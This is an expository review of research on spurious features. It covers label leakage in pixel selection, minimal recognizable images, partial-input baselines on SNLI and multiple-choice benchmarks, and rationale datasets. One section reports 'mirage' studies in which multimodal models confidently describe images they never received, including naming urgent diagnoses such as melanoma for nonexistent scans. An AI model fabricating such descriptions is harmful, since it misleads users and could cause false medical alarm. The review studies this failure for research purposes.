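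A day picture starts with a total of 1. Masking a bright pixel would lower the total to 0, and masking a dark pixel would raise it to 2, so backward selection masks the dark pixels first, and the total climbs to 3. It then has to mask bright pixels until only one is left and the total is back to 1, the same as for the complete picture. For a night picture, the last pixel left is always dark.

A pixel drawn at random from a day picture is bright only 60 percent of the time, so one pixel is weak evidence. But a new network trained on the pixels the search kept will learn that bright always means day, and it will correctly classify every test picture reduced in the same way. The improvement from 60 to 100 percent comes from the search, which used all five pixels to decide which one to keep.

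A person who sees one bright pixel and doesn't know how the search chose it should put the probability that the picture shows day at about 60 percent, while the new network should put it at 100 percent. These answers differ, but each is justified by the information it is based on, and neither relies on a spurious feature.

This is label leakage, where the way the evidence was selected reveals the label. In real images, the positions of the surviving pixels could reveal it too. If the pixels that serve as a network's evidence for ships are usually near the bottom of the picture, and those for airplanes near the top, a new network could learn to tell ships from airplanes by position alone.

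As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels to preserve the original network's predicted class, even when it was wrong, so the selection could not reveal the true label of an image that the network had misclassified. But it could still reveal the prediction, which was right more than 90 percent of the time.

If that happened, new networks of any design should do about as well as the network that selected their pixels. Carter and colleagues found roughly this when they trained each design on pixels selected by the others. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly.

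| Design that selected the pixels | That design on full images | New ResNet20 on the pixels | New ResNet18 on the pixels | New VGG16 on the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

The scores hardly vary within a row of the table. ResNet20 scores 94.9 percent on 51 pixels selected by ResNet18, compared with 92.5 percent on complete images. Removing 95 percent of a picture seems unlikely to help unless the selection passes on some of what ResNet18 computed from the whole picture. Carter and colleagues take the fact that the selected pixels also work for other model designs as evidence that the signals belong to the data and not to a particular model. The scores fit leakage through the selection at least as well, though they don't prove it.

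Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that the pixels contain a strong signal for networks in general. They gave the pixels selected by one ResNet18 to other networks trained on complete images. The ResNet18 that selected them got 94.8 percent right. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, got 25.8 percent right, a ResNet20 29.2 percent and a VGG16 27.5 percent.

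The other networks' scores are not far above the volunteers' 19.2 percent, although the volunteers saw a different sample. The remnants seem to have been almost as hard for these networks to classify as for people. Most of the disagreement is between the network that chose the pixels on one side and the other networks and people on the other.

Carter and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns, and that each network learns some of them. But there are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search might find a set that one network classifies confidently even if the network makes little use of those pixels in the complete image. Searching for pixels that the network gives a wrong label would help to separate these explanations. If the search could also reduce a picture of a cat to 51 pixels that the network confidently labels "ship", it would be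 more likely that the search produces the patterns.

For text, by contrast, the evidence suggests that the patterns are in the data. Feng and colleagues used one model to reduce 150 SNLI hypotheses, 50 from each class, and gave the results to a model of a different design. The second model gave the same answer as the first 81.3 percent of the time, whereas a model that always gave the same label would have matched only a third. A short hypothesis can be reduced in far fewer ways than an image, so the search is less likely to find a version that works for only one model by accident. Both models also saw the full premise, which would have helped them agree, but they still seem to have learned some of the same associations between particular words and labels.

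### What survives of the retraining result

Choosing the pixels at random avoids leakage, because the choice doesn't depend on the picture and so can't reveal its label. As described above, networks trained on random subsets reached 50 to 54 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.5 percent on ImageNet. This is the firmest evidence that sparse pixels contain real information.

On CIFAR-10, selected pixels give about 40 points more accuracy than random ones, and it is unclear how much of this gain comes from leakage. On ImageNet the gain is only 7 points, so most of what a new Inception v3 learned from selected pixels was also available from random ones.

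The ImageNet scores contain a further hint of leakage. When Carter and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses, Inception v3 did slightly better with random pixels (85.4 percent) than with selected ones (83.7 percent). For ResNet50, another standard network, the advantage of selected pixels shrank from 10 points on the first guess to less than 2 on the top five. If the selected pixels showed more of the object, they should have improved the second and third guesses too. A selection that mainly points to one class would be expected to help only the first guess.

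None of this shows that the information in random pixels is spurious. Ten percent of an ImageNet picture at this size is almost 9,000 pixels spread over the whole scene, and people might be able to make out a lot from them. The volunteers saw only selected pixels from the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Someone would have to test people on random pixels to show that these contain signals that networks can use but people can't.

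Jacovi and Goldberg identified a related problem with classifiers that first select part of the input and then predict from it. As Hase and colleagues recount, the selection may come after the decision, even though people assume the selected part led to it. Hase and colleagues also describe a proposal by Jethani and colleagues to evaluate the evidence with a separate model trained on masked inputs. If its training used only random masks, that model could not learn what a particular search tends to keep.

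In the five-pixel example, a judge trained on random pixels would be given one bright pixel and predict "day" with 60 percent confidence. It would be right every time, because the search leaves only bright pixels in day pictures, so we would have to look at its confidence rather than its accuracy to see that the pixel itself is weak evidence. However, Hase and colleagues note that a separate judge may not reflect how the original model makes its decisions.

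The same problem limits the retraining experiment. Training a new network shows what can be learned from the pixels, but the original network may have learned something else. Carter and colleagues tested the retrained ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16 on complete images, where the networks scored only 21, 21 and 42 percent. Low scores are expected because complete images were unfamiliar to the retrained networks. But we can't learn much about how the original network handles ordinary photographs from networks that do this badly on them.

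### Who chose the remnant?

All of these experiments used a machine to select what people saw. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) used people's answers instead. In these cropping experiments, which Funke and colleagues later revisited, they reduced an image's size or resolution by 20 percent at a time until they reached a version that at least half of people recognized, but that fewer than half recognized after any further reduction. This minimal recognizable image can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels.

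In *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017) found that participants consistently identified about eight parts in a single minimal image, such as an ear or the knot of a tie. But when the researchers recolored no more than four pixels to match their surroundings, for example the dark spot that formed a horse's eye, far fewer people could recognize some of the images. If a machine depended on four pixels in this way, people would probably take it as evidence that the machine was using the wrong features.

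The recognition gap is the drop in success rate when a minimal image is reduced once more. It averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision algorithms. A small gap can mean that an observer is robust to the reduction or that it recognized neither version. According to *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019), neural networks can't recognize people's minimal images even after training on such images. If an algorithm already fails on the larger crop, its success rate can't drop much further.

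Srivastava and colleagues then looked for crops that are critical for networks, meaning that moving the frame by one pixel, or shortening its sides by two, switched the network's answer between right and wrong. They had three networks classify every possible square crop of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs, which took about five minutes per photograph on eight GPUs. For one network, almost 8% of crops were critical when their sides were a fifth as long as the photograph's shorter side. When the sides were four fifths as long, almost 2% were critical.

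Twenty people saw 40 of these crops, and another 20 saw the slightly smaller versions. The two groups' success rates differed by 14.5 points on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 points on the same pairs.

Funke and colleagues followed the original procedure more closely. Their network, BagNet-33, classifies pictures from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so it can handle small crops. At each step they kept the crop with the highest network confidence, and they stopped when confidence fell below 0.5 for every smaller version. For a picture of a pair of glasses, confidence dropped from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in the last step.

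| Who determined the crops | Gap for people | Gap for machines |
|---|---|---|
| People (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Networks, from all possible crops (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| A network, step by step (Funke and colleagues) | not measured | 0.99 |

The largest gap in each row belongs to the observer whose successes and failures determined the crops, partly because of how the crops were selected. Srivastava and colleagues chose pairs in which a network got one crop right and the other wrong, so its confidence was bound to differ between them, while people's responses did not affect the choice. The human figure of 0.71 has a similar problem. Ullman and colleagues averaged only over images that more than 65 percent of people recognized and reduced versions that fewer than 20 percent recognized, which guarantees a gap of at least 0.45.

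The gap of 0.99 also doesn't show that networks are more fragile than people. It comes from only three photographs, because BagNet-33 didn't reliably recognize the other six that Funke and colleagues tried, although the gap was also large on a bigger set of ImageNet pictures. It measures one network's confidence, while the human figure measures how many people succeed. A network whose confidence is nearly always close to 0 or 1 will tend to have a large gap. Funke and colleagues conclude only that both people and machines can recognize small crops and that both fail suddenly when the crops get smaller.

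Unfamiliarity with small crops could have contributed to the networks' sudden failures, but it doesn't seem to explain them fully. In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes, so each network had been trained on patches of the size it classified. As the patches shrank, confidence in the right answer still fell by more than 0.5 between one size and the next in 3,492 of 5,000 test images. This figure is based on the largest drop in each image, so it overstates how sudden a typical step is, but many of the drops were clearly steep.

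The crops do seem to differ in location between people and networks. Srivastava and colleagues found that in six of Ullman and colleagues' pictures, the areas critical for people and for networks overlapped by less than 6 percent. People's minimal crops of an eagle showed its head or wing, while the network's fragile crops contained mostly background. This difference matters more to the question of spurious features than the size of the gap, since the background may well change in new data. But a fragile crop is by definition one that the network only just gets right or wrong, so its location doesn't show what the network relies on when the whole eagle is visible.

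### Conditions for a fair comparison

If an experiment shows people only remnants selected by a model, their failure to classify them could mean that the model uses strange features or that the remnants weren't selected for people. A better design would show both people and models three sets of remnants of the same size, one selected by a model, one selected by people and one drawn at random. The scores on model-selected remnants should come from a second model that wasn't used to select them. If that model also answers confidently where people can't, the pattern is probably not a quirk of the first model. The SNLI remnants nearly passed this check, and the CIFAR-10 pixels mostly failed it.

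Both the model and the people also need some experience with stripped inputs. The model could be trained on random masks, as in Hase and colleagues' work. People could practice on labeled examples, which the CIFAR-10 volunteers never had. Ideally, these examples would also be randomly masked, because selected masks could teach people the same leaked clues that a retrained network can learn.

The answers from people and models must also be comparable. Both should choose from the same labels, be able to say they can't tell, and report how sure they are. Studies of the recognition gap have compared the percentage of people who are right with the confidence of one model, but these are different quantities.

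Even a fair comparison of leftover patterns would show only what is sufficient for an answer. To find out whether a model relies on the same evidence in complete inputs, researchers have to change those inputs. Funke and colleagues did this with drawings of an outline that was either closed or open, set among distractor lines. A ResNet-50 classified 99.95 percent of them correctly. BagNet-33, which can use only small patches, was right almost 90 percent of the time, apparently because a loose end on a short line usually meant the outline was open.

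To check whether ResNet-50 relied on the same clue, Funke and colleagues tested both networks, without retraining, on drawings in which some of the distractors were short lines too, which made the clue unreliable. BagNet-33 failed on these drawings, but ResNet-50 still did well. So ResNet-50 evidently didn't depend on the small patches, even though they had been enough for a good score.

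## What does it show when a model answers without the question or the image?

Input reduction and backward selection remove different words or pixels from each example, and the choice of what to remove can reveal the answer. Researchers can avoid this by removing the same component from every example, such as the whole question or the whole image. If a model still does better than guessing, the part that remains must contain information about the answer.

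A partial-input baseline is a model trained or prompted with a whole component of the input missing. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, then train a new model from scratch and test it on the reduced examples. Like the networks retrained on selected pixels, the new model is tested on the kind of input it was trained on, but it isn't the model people usually want to know about.

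### Hypotheses without premises

The best-known baselines date from 2018, when several groups trained models on the hypotheses in SNLI without the premises. A simple model by Gururangan and colleagues chose the right label for 67 percent of the test examples, about twice the rate expected from guessing among three labels, even though in principle nobody can tell whether "A boy is crying" follows from a sentence they haven't read. Feng and colleagues later reached 70.1 percent with a model based on BERT, which scored 88.3 percent when it was also given the premises.

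The extra information comes from the way people wrote the dataset. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote hypotheses to fit each of the three labels. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, report that the workers often used "no", "sleeping" and "cat" to contradict a premise, and "instrument" and "touching" in hypotheses that followed from it. "Sleeping" is probably common because it easily contradicts a caption about people who are active. We have little reason to expect "sleeping" to signal a contradiction in sentences that other people wrote for other purposes, so it is a spurious feature in the sense used here.

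People who read one hypothesis at a time can't find this pattern. As Feng and colleagues point out, it is visible only across the whole dataset, and SNLI contains 570,000 sentence pairs. A model that labels "A man is sleeping" correctly has learned something about the crowd workers that a human reader could not have learned. In this case, disagreement between the model and the reader would correctly indicate a spurious feature.

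### From the dataset to the model

People have used high partial-input scores to support three different claims:

1. The dataset contains a shortcut, because part of the input is enough to predict the label.
2. A model could learn this shortcut.
3. A particular model, trained on complete examples, uses the shortcut when it has the complete input.

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists and that at least one model could learn it. It doesn't show what a model trained on the full input has learned, because that model may rely on other evidence even when the partial input is enough to answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to training a person, who would have to learn shortcuts if given only hypotheses and labels but might learn the task properly if given the premises too.

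Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by editing the context. They trained one RoBERTa model on only SNLI's hypotheses, which reached an accuracy of 0.70, and another on complete pairs, which reached 0.91. They then selected test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple model based on short word sequences labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain shortcuts. They rewrote each example's premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same.

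One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl was walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that ignores the premise gives the same label both times, so it gets at least one wrong.

The table shows how often the model trained on complete pairs chose the new label, with 50 edited examples for each change.

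| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

Another 300 edited examples came from a related task, in which the model decides whether an additional sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Accuracy on these was 0.75 and 0.76 for the two changes. The simple word-sequence model got only 16 percent of the edited SNLI examples right, even though it had both sentences. RoBERTa must therefore have used the premise in most cases, although a shortcut was available. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong baseline is reason to suspect that a model ignores the context, but does not prove it.

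The score of 0.42 contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70 percent. With 50 examples, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between this score and the others. A neutral hypothesis often adds a detail that the caption doesn't mention, and the model may have learned to treat such details as a sign of "neutral", even when the new premise supplies them. The edits could also have produced harder examples or more debatable labels, since the two annotators didn't always agree. The average over the six kinds of change is 0.73, well below the model's 0.91 on ordinary examples, so the model may rely on the shortcut to some extent.

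Editing premises by hand is slow, so Elazar and colleagues swapped them automatically. They took pairs that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a random other pair. They replaced the premise instead of deleting it so that the input would still resemble the model's training data. After the swap, the premise might be "The dog barked" while the hypothesis is still about some men, so the correct label is almost always neutral. The percentage of the model's labels that change measures how much it uses the premise.

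Elazar and colleagues trained twelve language models separately on each dataset and found that attentiveness varied widely between datasets. On RTE, a small inference dataset, it was between 97 and 100 percent. On MNLI, it ranged from 47 to 82 percent, so some models kept about half of their answers when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. The high accuracy of hypothesis-only models on MNLI had correctly pointed to this problem. They reached up to 62 percent, compared with 35 percent for always giving the most common label.

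Reading comprehension gave the opposite result. On three datasets, partial-input models beat the most common label by 32 to 71 points, but models with the full input still changed their answers more than 95 percent of the time after a swap. Across all the datasets, full-input models were usually attentive when the partial-input baseline was weak, but a strong baseline didn't show whether they were.

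High attentiveness can also be misleading. Elazar and colleagues note that a model could pass just by checking whether the two sentences share words, since random pairs rarely do. After they added swapped pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data, T5-large's attentiveness on MNLI rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3 percent. The model may have learned to read the premise more carefully, or only to recognize mismatched pairs. Edits like those by Srikanth and Rudinger are harder to pass by checking for shared words, because the new premise is still about the girl and the ox.

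### Shortcuts that need both parts

A failed baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is sound either. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together reveal the label, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can't use them.

| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
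| Premise contains C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise contains E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so a single code word doesn't help predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right using only the code words, but a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can't learn to do this. Showing people and models one half of the input would therefore not reveal the reliance on code words.

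Feng and colleagues looked for something similar in the real dataset by giving their hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent. That gain equals 15 percent of the examples researchers call "hard", meaning those a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but when the noun was added it correctly answered "contradiction". Similar training examples had premises in which children smile at a camera, and smiling contradicts crying. Feng and colleagues call the word useless to people, but they did not test this with human readers. Someone who knew that the premise was a photo caption ending in "camera" might well guess that the boy was smiling. The link between cameras and smiles also exists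 outside SNLI, so it is less clearly spurious than the link between "sleeping" and "contradiction".

The single noun also shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the full model uses it would require premises edited so that a child is crying at a camera or smiling at something else.

### Answers without questions

Large language models can take a partial-input test without new training, because a prompt can leave out part of the task. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests without the questions. The tests were ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense), and each prompt contained between 5 and 25 solved examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than always picking the most common letter would have.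 The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. LLaMA-2 may have used differences in style to pick the correct answers.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether this success came from memorized answers. They gave the models the questions but made the choices useless, for example by printing the correct answer four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well on this. The models did better than always guessing the most common letter only once, and barely.

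They then asked about each choice separately, so that a model could not compare it with the others. If a model called n choices true and the right one was among them, it scored 1/n, the expected score from guessing among the n. It scored 0 if it called only wrong choices true, and 0.25 if it called none true. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the choices together, so they apparently also used relations between the choices.

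A model can use those relations to work out what the question was. Balepur and colleagues had LLaMA-2 write a question to fit the choices and then answer it. Of 43 invented questions that made sense and led to the correct answer, 42 percent had the same meaning as the original. None of the questions that led to a wrong answer did.

A follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), tested 12 newer models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. Without the questions, all of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent right on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved these scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, but it helped much more often when the models were given the question.

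The written reasoning contained five strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Living things need energy to survive, so that option is true |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders don't eat grass |
| Noticing patterns | Three of the options are nonrenewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

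On ARC, the question that models guessed matched the original in 83 percent of cases when they went on to answer correctly, and in 9 percent when they answered incorrectly. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. Shallow cues were more common in failures than in successes.

Guessing a question from its answer choices requires knowledge of the subject. Suppose the choices are "measure the plant once", "measure several plants", "measure only the tallest plant" and "write down the height you expect". A reader who knows that one measurement can mislead, and that picking the tallest plant would bias the result, can work out that the question is probably about getting a reliable result and that the second choice answers it. The question was probably meant to test those facts, which are also true outside the test. By contrast, choosing 1.5 because it is "the messiest number" requires no knowledge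 of the subject, and this shortcut could stop working if the wrong answers were different.

A model also doesn't need to guess the question once it has the question, so it can be good at guessing and still read carefully. In the plant example, people would do well too, so the model's success wouldn't count as human-model disagreement.

The evidence for these strategies comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. The models mostly kept the same answer after they wrote out their reasoning, GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its reasoning more than 90 percent of the time, and the reasoning mentioned clues that the researchers had planted. These checks show that the reasoning is consistent with the answers, but not that it is complete. The models might also have remembered some of the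 questions, though none of their guesses matched an original question word for word.

For one question, changing the choices supported the model's written explanation of its answer. The question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, and its explanation was that the engine was the only choice not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer, the model chose the bottle instead. The cue was clearly shallow, but the experiment doesn't show that the model also used it when it had the question.

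Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on shortcuts in the answer choices. They paired questions that share the same two choices but have different answers, such as "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the questions can't beat chance on these pairs. On 820 such questions from six datasets, 12 models ranked nearly the same as on the original tests, with a correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. So none of the models owed its rank mainly to shortcuts in the choices. However, the rankings would also match if all the models relied on shortcuts to a similar degree, so the result doesn't show how much any one of them did.

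### Better models need less of the input

Models can still use these strategies on many current benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models could answer 49 percent of the questions in twelve such benchmarks from the choices alone, from 13 percent for QASC to 88 percent for PIQA. When models also saw the questions, their accuracy was 84.5 percent on the questions they could answer this way and 69.0 percent on the rest. Shortcuts may explain the difference, but questions that a model can answer from the choices alone are probably also easier in other ways.

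One remedy is to remove the questions that a model can answer from the answer choices alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this with 11,990 questions from an exam for judges in Ukraine. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question eight times, given only the four choices in random order. It was right 38.3 percent of the time and answered 1,419 questions correctly in all eight attempts, whereas guessing would produce about 0.2. Ovcharov removed every question it got right at least five times, along with a small number for which it gave too few usable answers. On the remaining 8,128, it scored 20.4 percent, slightly below chance. But GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, got 51.5 percent of them right without seeing the question.

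Some apparent success turned out to be a preference for a position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent because it chose A for 92 percent of the questions, and A was correct more often than the other letters. To correct for this, Ovcharov moved the right answer to each of the four positions in turn. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks the four letters with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. Its accuracy is p₁ when the right answer is at A, p₂ when it is at B, and so on, so its average accuracy is

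(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4 = 1/4,

whatever its preferences. Anything above 25 percent must come from the content of the choices. By this measure, GPT-5.6 gained 26.5 points from the content and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.0, while most of the 18 models tested gained at most about 3.

The strongest models may answer correctly without the question because they know more law. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do, and the right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions". A wrong answer replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the law's wording. Someone who knows the civil code could probably spot the right answer without reading the question. Copying from legal texts doesn't explain the scores, since a program that searched Ukrainian legislation for each choice got only 12.8 percent right. The problem disappeared on another legal test, LEXam, whose choices are references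 such as "i and iii" that mean nothing without the question.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a medical study of twelve models, also found that the models best at reconstructing hidden questions from their four answer choices tended to score highest on the ordinary test. The strongest model could reconstruct about 25 percent of the questions. The models that did well on both may have had more medical knowledge, or their training data may have included more of the questions.

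These results complicate the use of human-model disagreement as a warning that a model relies on spurious features. If a more capable model can answer from less evidence, it will disagree more often with people who can't, even if it doesn't rely on spurious features.

### Answers about missing images

Models that handle both images and text often answer questions about an image they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the title word for cases where a model describes the missing image without expressing doubt. They put together 200 such questions and gave them to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several other models. On average, every model produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time. With added instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When asked to diagnose medical images that didn't exist,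 Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack.

Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models still answered many questions correctly, keeping on average 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with them.

This ratio overstates how much the text reveals, because it counts lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5 percent right with the images and 43.8 percent without them, so it kept 71 percent of its accuracy. With five choices per question, guessing would score 20 percent. If we subtract this from both scores, GPT-5.1 still kept 57 percent of its advantage over guessing, which is a lot for questions meant to test vision.

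Asadi and colleagues also trained a traditional partial-input baseline, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images. They trained it on more than 570,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It had learned how the benchmark's wording relates to its answers, which radiologists had no reason to study. The result shows that the benchmark contains strong shortcuts, but it provides little evidence about whether the leading models use them.

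A model's answers also depend on whether it is told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 the usual questions without the images. In what they call mirage mode, they didn't mention the missing image. In guess mode, they told the model that there was no image and asked for its best guess. The model had the same evidence about the answer in both modes, but it was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 college subjects, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guess mode for 5, and tied for 2.

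Asadi and colleagues infer that the model uses hidden patterns in mirage mode that it doesn't use when told to guess. They may be right, but the instruction to guess could also change how long the model reasons or how cautiously it answers. Whatever the cause, a benchmark designer who tests for shortcuts by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

### Does the model use the image when it has one?

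Asadi and colleagues say that none of this proves the models ignore images they do have, but some of their results help with this question. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of each benchmark. Luck accounts for part of this, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five choices would be right on 49 percent of the questions. Asadi and colleagues then tested the models on the remaining questions with the images.

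GPT-5.1 got 67.1 percent of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right. It had failed all of these questions without the images, so it must have used the images for most of them. It got only 15.4 percent of the remaining MicroVQA questions right, which is worse than guessing. The text may have kept leading it to the same wrong answers, although these questions may also be unusually difficult. As Elazar and colleagues found with text, a model can ignore part of the input on one dataset and use it on another.

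In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) ran an experiment much like the edited premises, using images that contradict the expected answer, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted an image only if the model gave the expected answer without it, then checked whether adding the image changed the answer. Across eleven open models, the models switched to the answer that fit the image 64 to 82 percent of the time. The models evidently use images, but in about a fifth to a third of these cases they kept the answer they gave without one.

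Vankadaru and DuTell also checked which part of the image mattered. Turning the unexpected object gray weakened most models' preference for the correct answer, while graying an equally large area elsewhere made almost no difference. This suggests that the models were responding to that object rather than another clue. However, the pictures were chosen to be surprising, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary photographs, where expectations are usually right.

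*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with and without the image and labeled an answer "mirage-like" if the two versions agreed and used similar words. Simple classifiers could partly recognize such answers from the model's internal activity while the image was present. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from habits in the text, and others from something like a false image inside the model. But their labels are only a rough guide, because if the question suggests pneumonia and the X-ray shows it, a model that uses the X-ray will give the same answer as one that ignores it.

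Most of the other replies try to stop mirages. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models produced mirages in 57 to 75 percent of cases when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. A separate program that checks whether the image and question match reduced this to 7.5 percent. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that additional training lowered the rate from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. The trained models stopped answering questions about blank images, but they still sometimes answered when given a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's scan, and sometimes declined when the image was valid. Both methods are useful protection against a failed upload, but like an "invalid" label for scrambled sentences, they don't show that a model uses better evidence when it does answer.

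### Did people get the same stripped questions?

The recent studies of missing questions and images tested models but not people on the reduced input, so they didn't measure human-model disagreement. Balepur and colleagues compare their models' strategies to those of students who guess on exams, but they didn't test students on the choices alone. Ovcharov says he didn't test human readers. Asadi and colleagues compare their text-only model with the benchmark scores of radiologists who had the X-rays.

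Older studies of questions about images tested people without the image. In *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), people answered 40.8 percent of the questions correctly without the image and 83.3 percent with it. In *Visual7W* (2015), groups of five workers chose among four answers by majority vote. They got 35.3 percent right without the image, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 96.6 percent with the image. On "why" questions they got 43.9 percent right without the image, probably because common sense often suggests a reason. Since people can answer some of these questions without the image, a model's above-chance score isn't enough to show that it disagrees with them.

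The clearest direct comparison uses DAQUAR, a set of questions about 1,449 photographs of indoor scenes. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2016) had people answer the questions without seeing the photographs. According to the paper's 2015 version, people got 7.9 percent right, while a model given only the questions got 17.2 percent. With the photographs as well, the same type of model got only 19.4 percent.

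As in the CIFAR-10 test, only the model had seen training examples. From these, the model had learned which answers were common in this dataset and how the annotators worded them, while people had only their general knowledge of rooms.

People also did much worse than models in *Shared Imagination* (2024), which used multiple-choice questions that language models had made up. The researchers tried 340 of these questions themselves and struggled with most of them. Choosing the answer whose text was most predictable to a model worked only about as well as the human guesses, so the models were apparently using something more complicated. This shows that models can share cues that people miss, but it doesn't show how people would do on stripped benchmark questions, because nothing had been removed from these ones.

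A fair test would also have to give people and the model the same instructions. People know when an image is missing, so they are always in guess mode. If researchers compare them with a model in mirage mode, part of the difference may come from the instructions. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) offers a workable design for collecting the human answers. Three annotators labeled each example first from one component alone, such as a video without sound, then from the other alone, and finally from both. They rated their confidence from 0 to 5 each time. To keep the judgments independent, the researchers took each label in a set from a different annotator.

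## Do models that agree with human rationales generalize better?

Few of the studies so far asked people to answer from the same stripped inputs as the models. In rationale datasets, which cover hundreds of thousands of examples, people instead marked the words that justify each label. Researchers can compare these marks with the words a model seems to use. If disagreement about evidence is a sign that a model relies on spurious features, models that match the marks should do better on new data, and training a model to match them should make it more robust.

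### How a rationale benchmark works

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER from seven existing datasets. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against Wikipedia and deciding whether a treatment had an effect based on a report of a medical trial. Most of the human rationales, the passages people marked as evidence, already existed, but some covered only enough evidence to justify the label. To get all of the evidence for some test examples, they hired freelancers for the film reviews, crowd workers for a set of yes-or-no questions and doctors for the trial reports.

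The annotators read the whole text and marked the words that support a label. Someone who saw only those words might not be able to recover the label, so a rationale is different from minimal evidence.

The instructions also affect what people mark. One of the seven datasets, e-SNLI, adds rationales to the sentence pairs in SNLI. For a contradiction, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence, but for a neutral pair they could mark only words in the hypothesis. A model that matched these marks perfectly would seem to ignore the premise of every neutral pair, like a model that uses a hypothesis-only shortcut.

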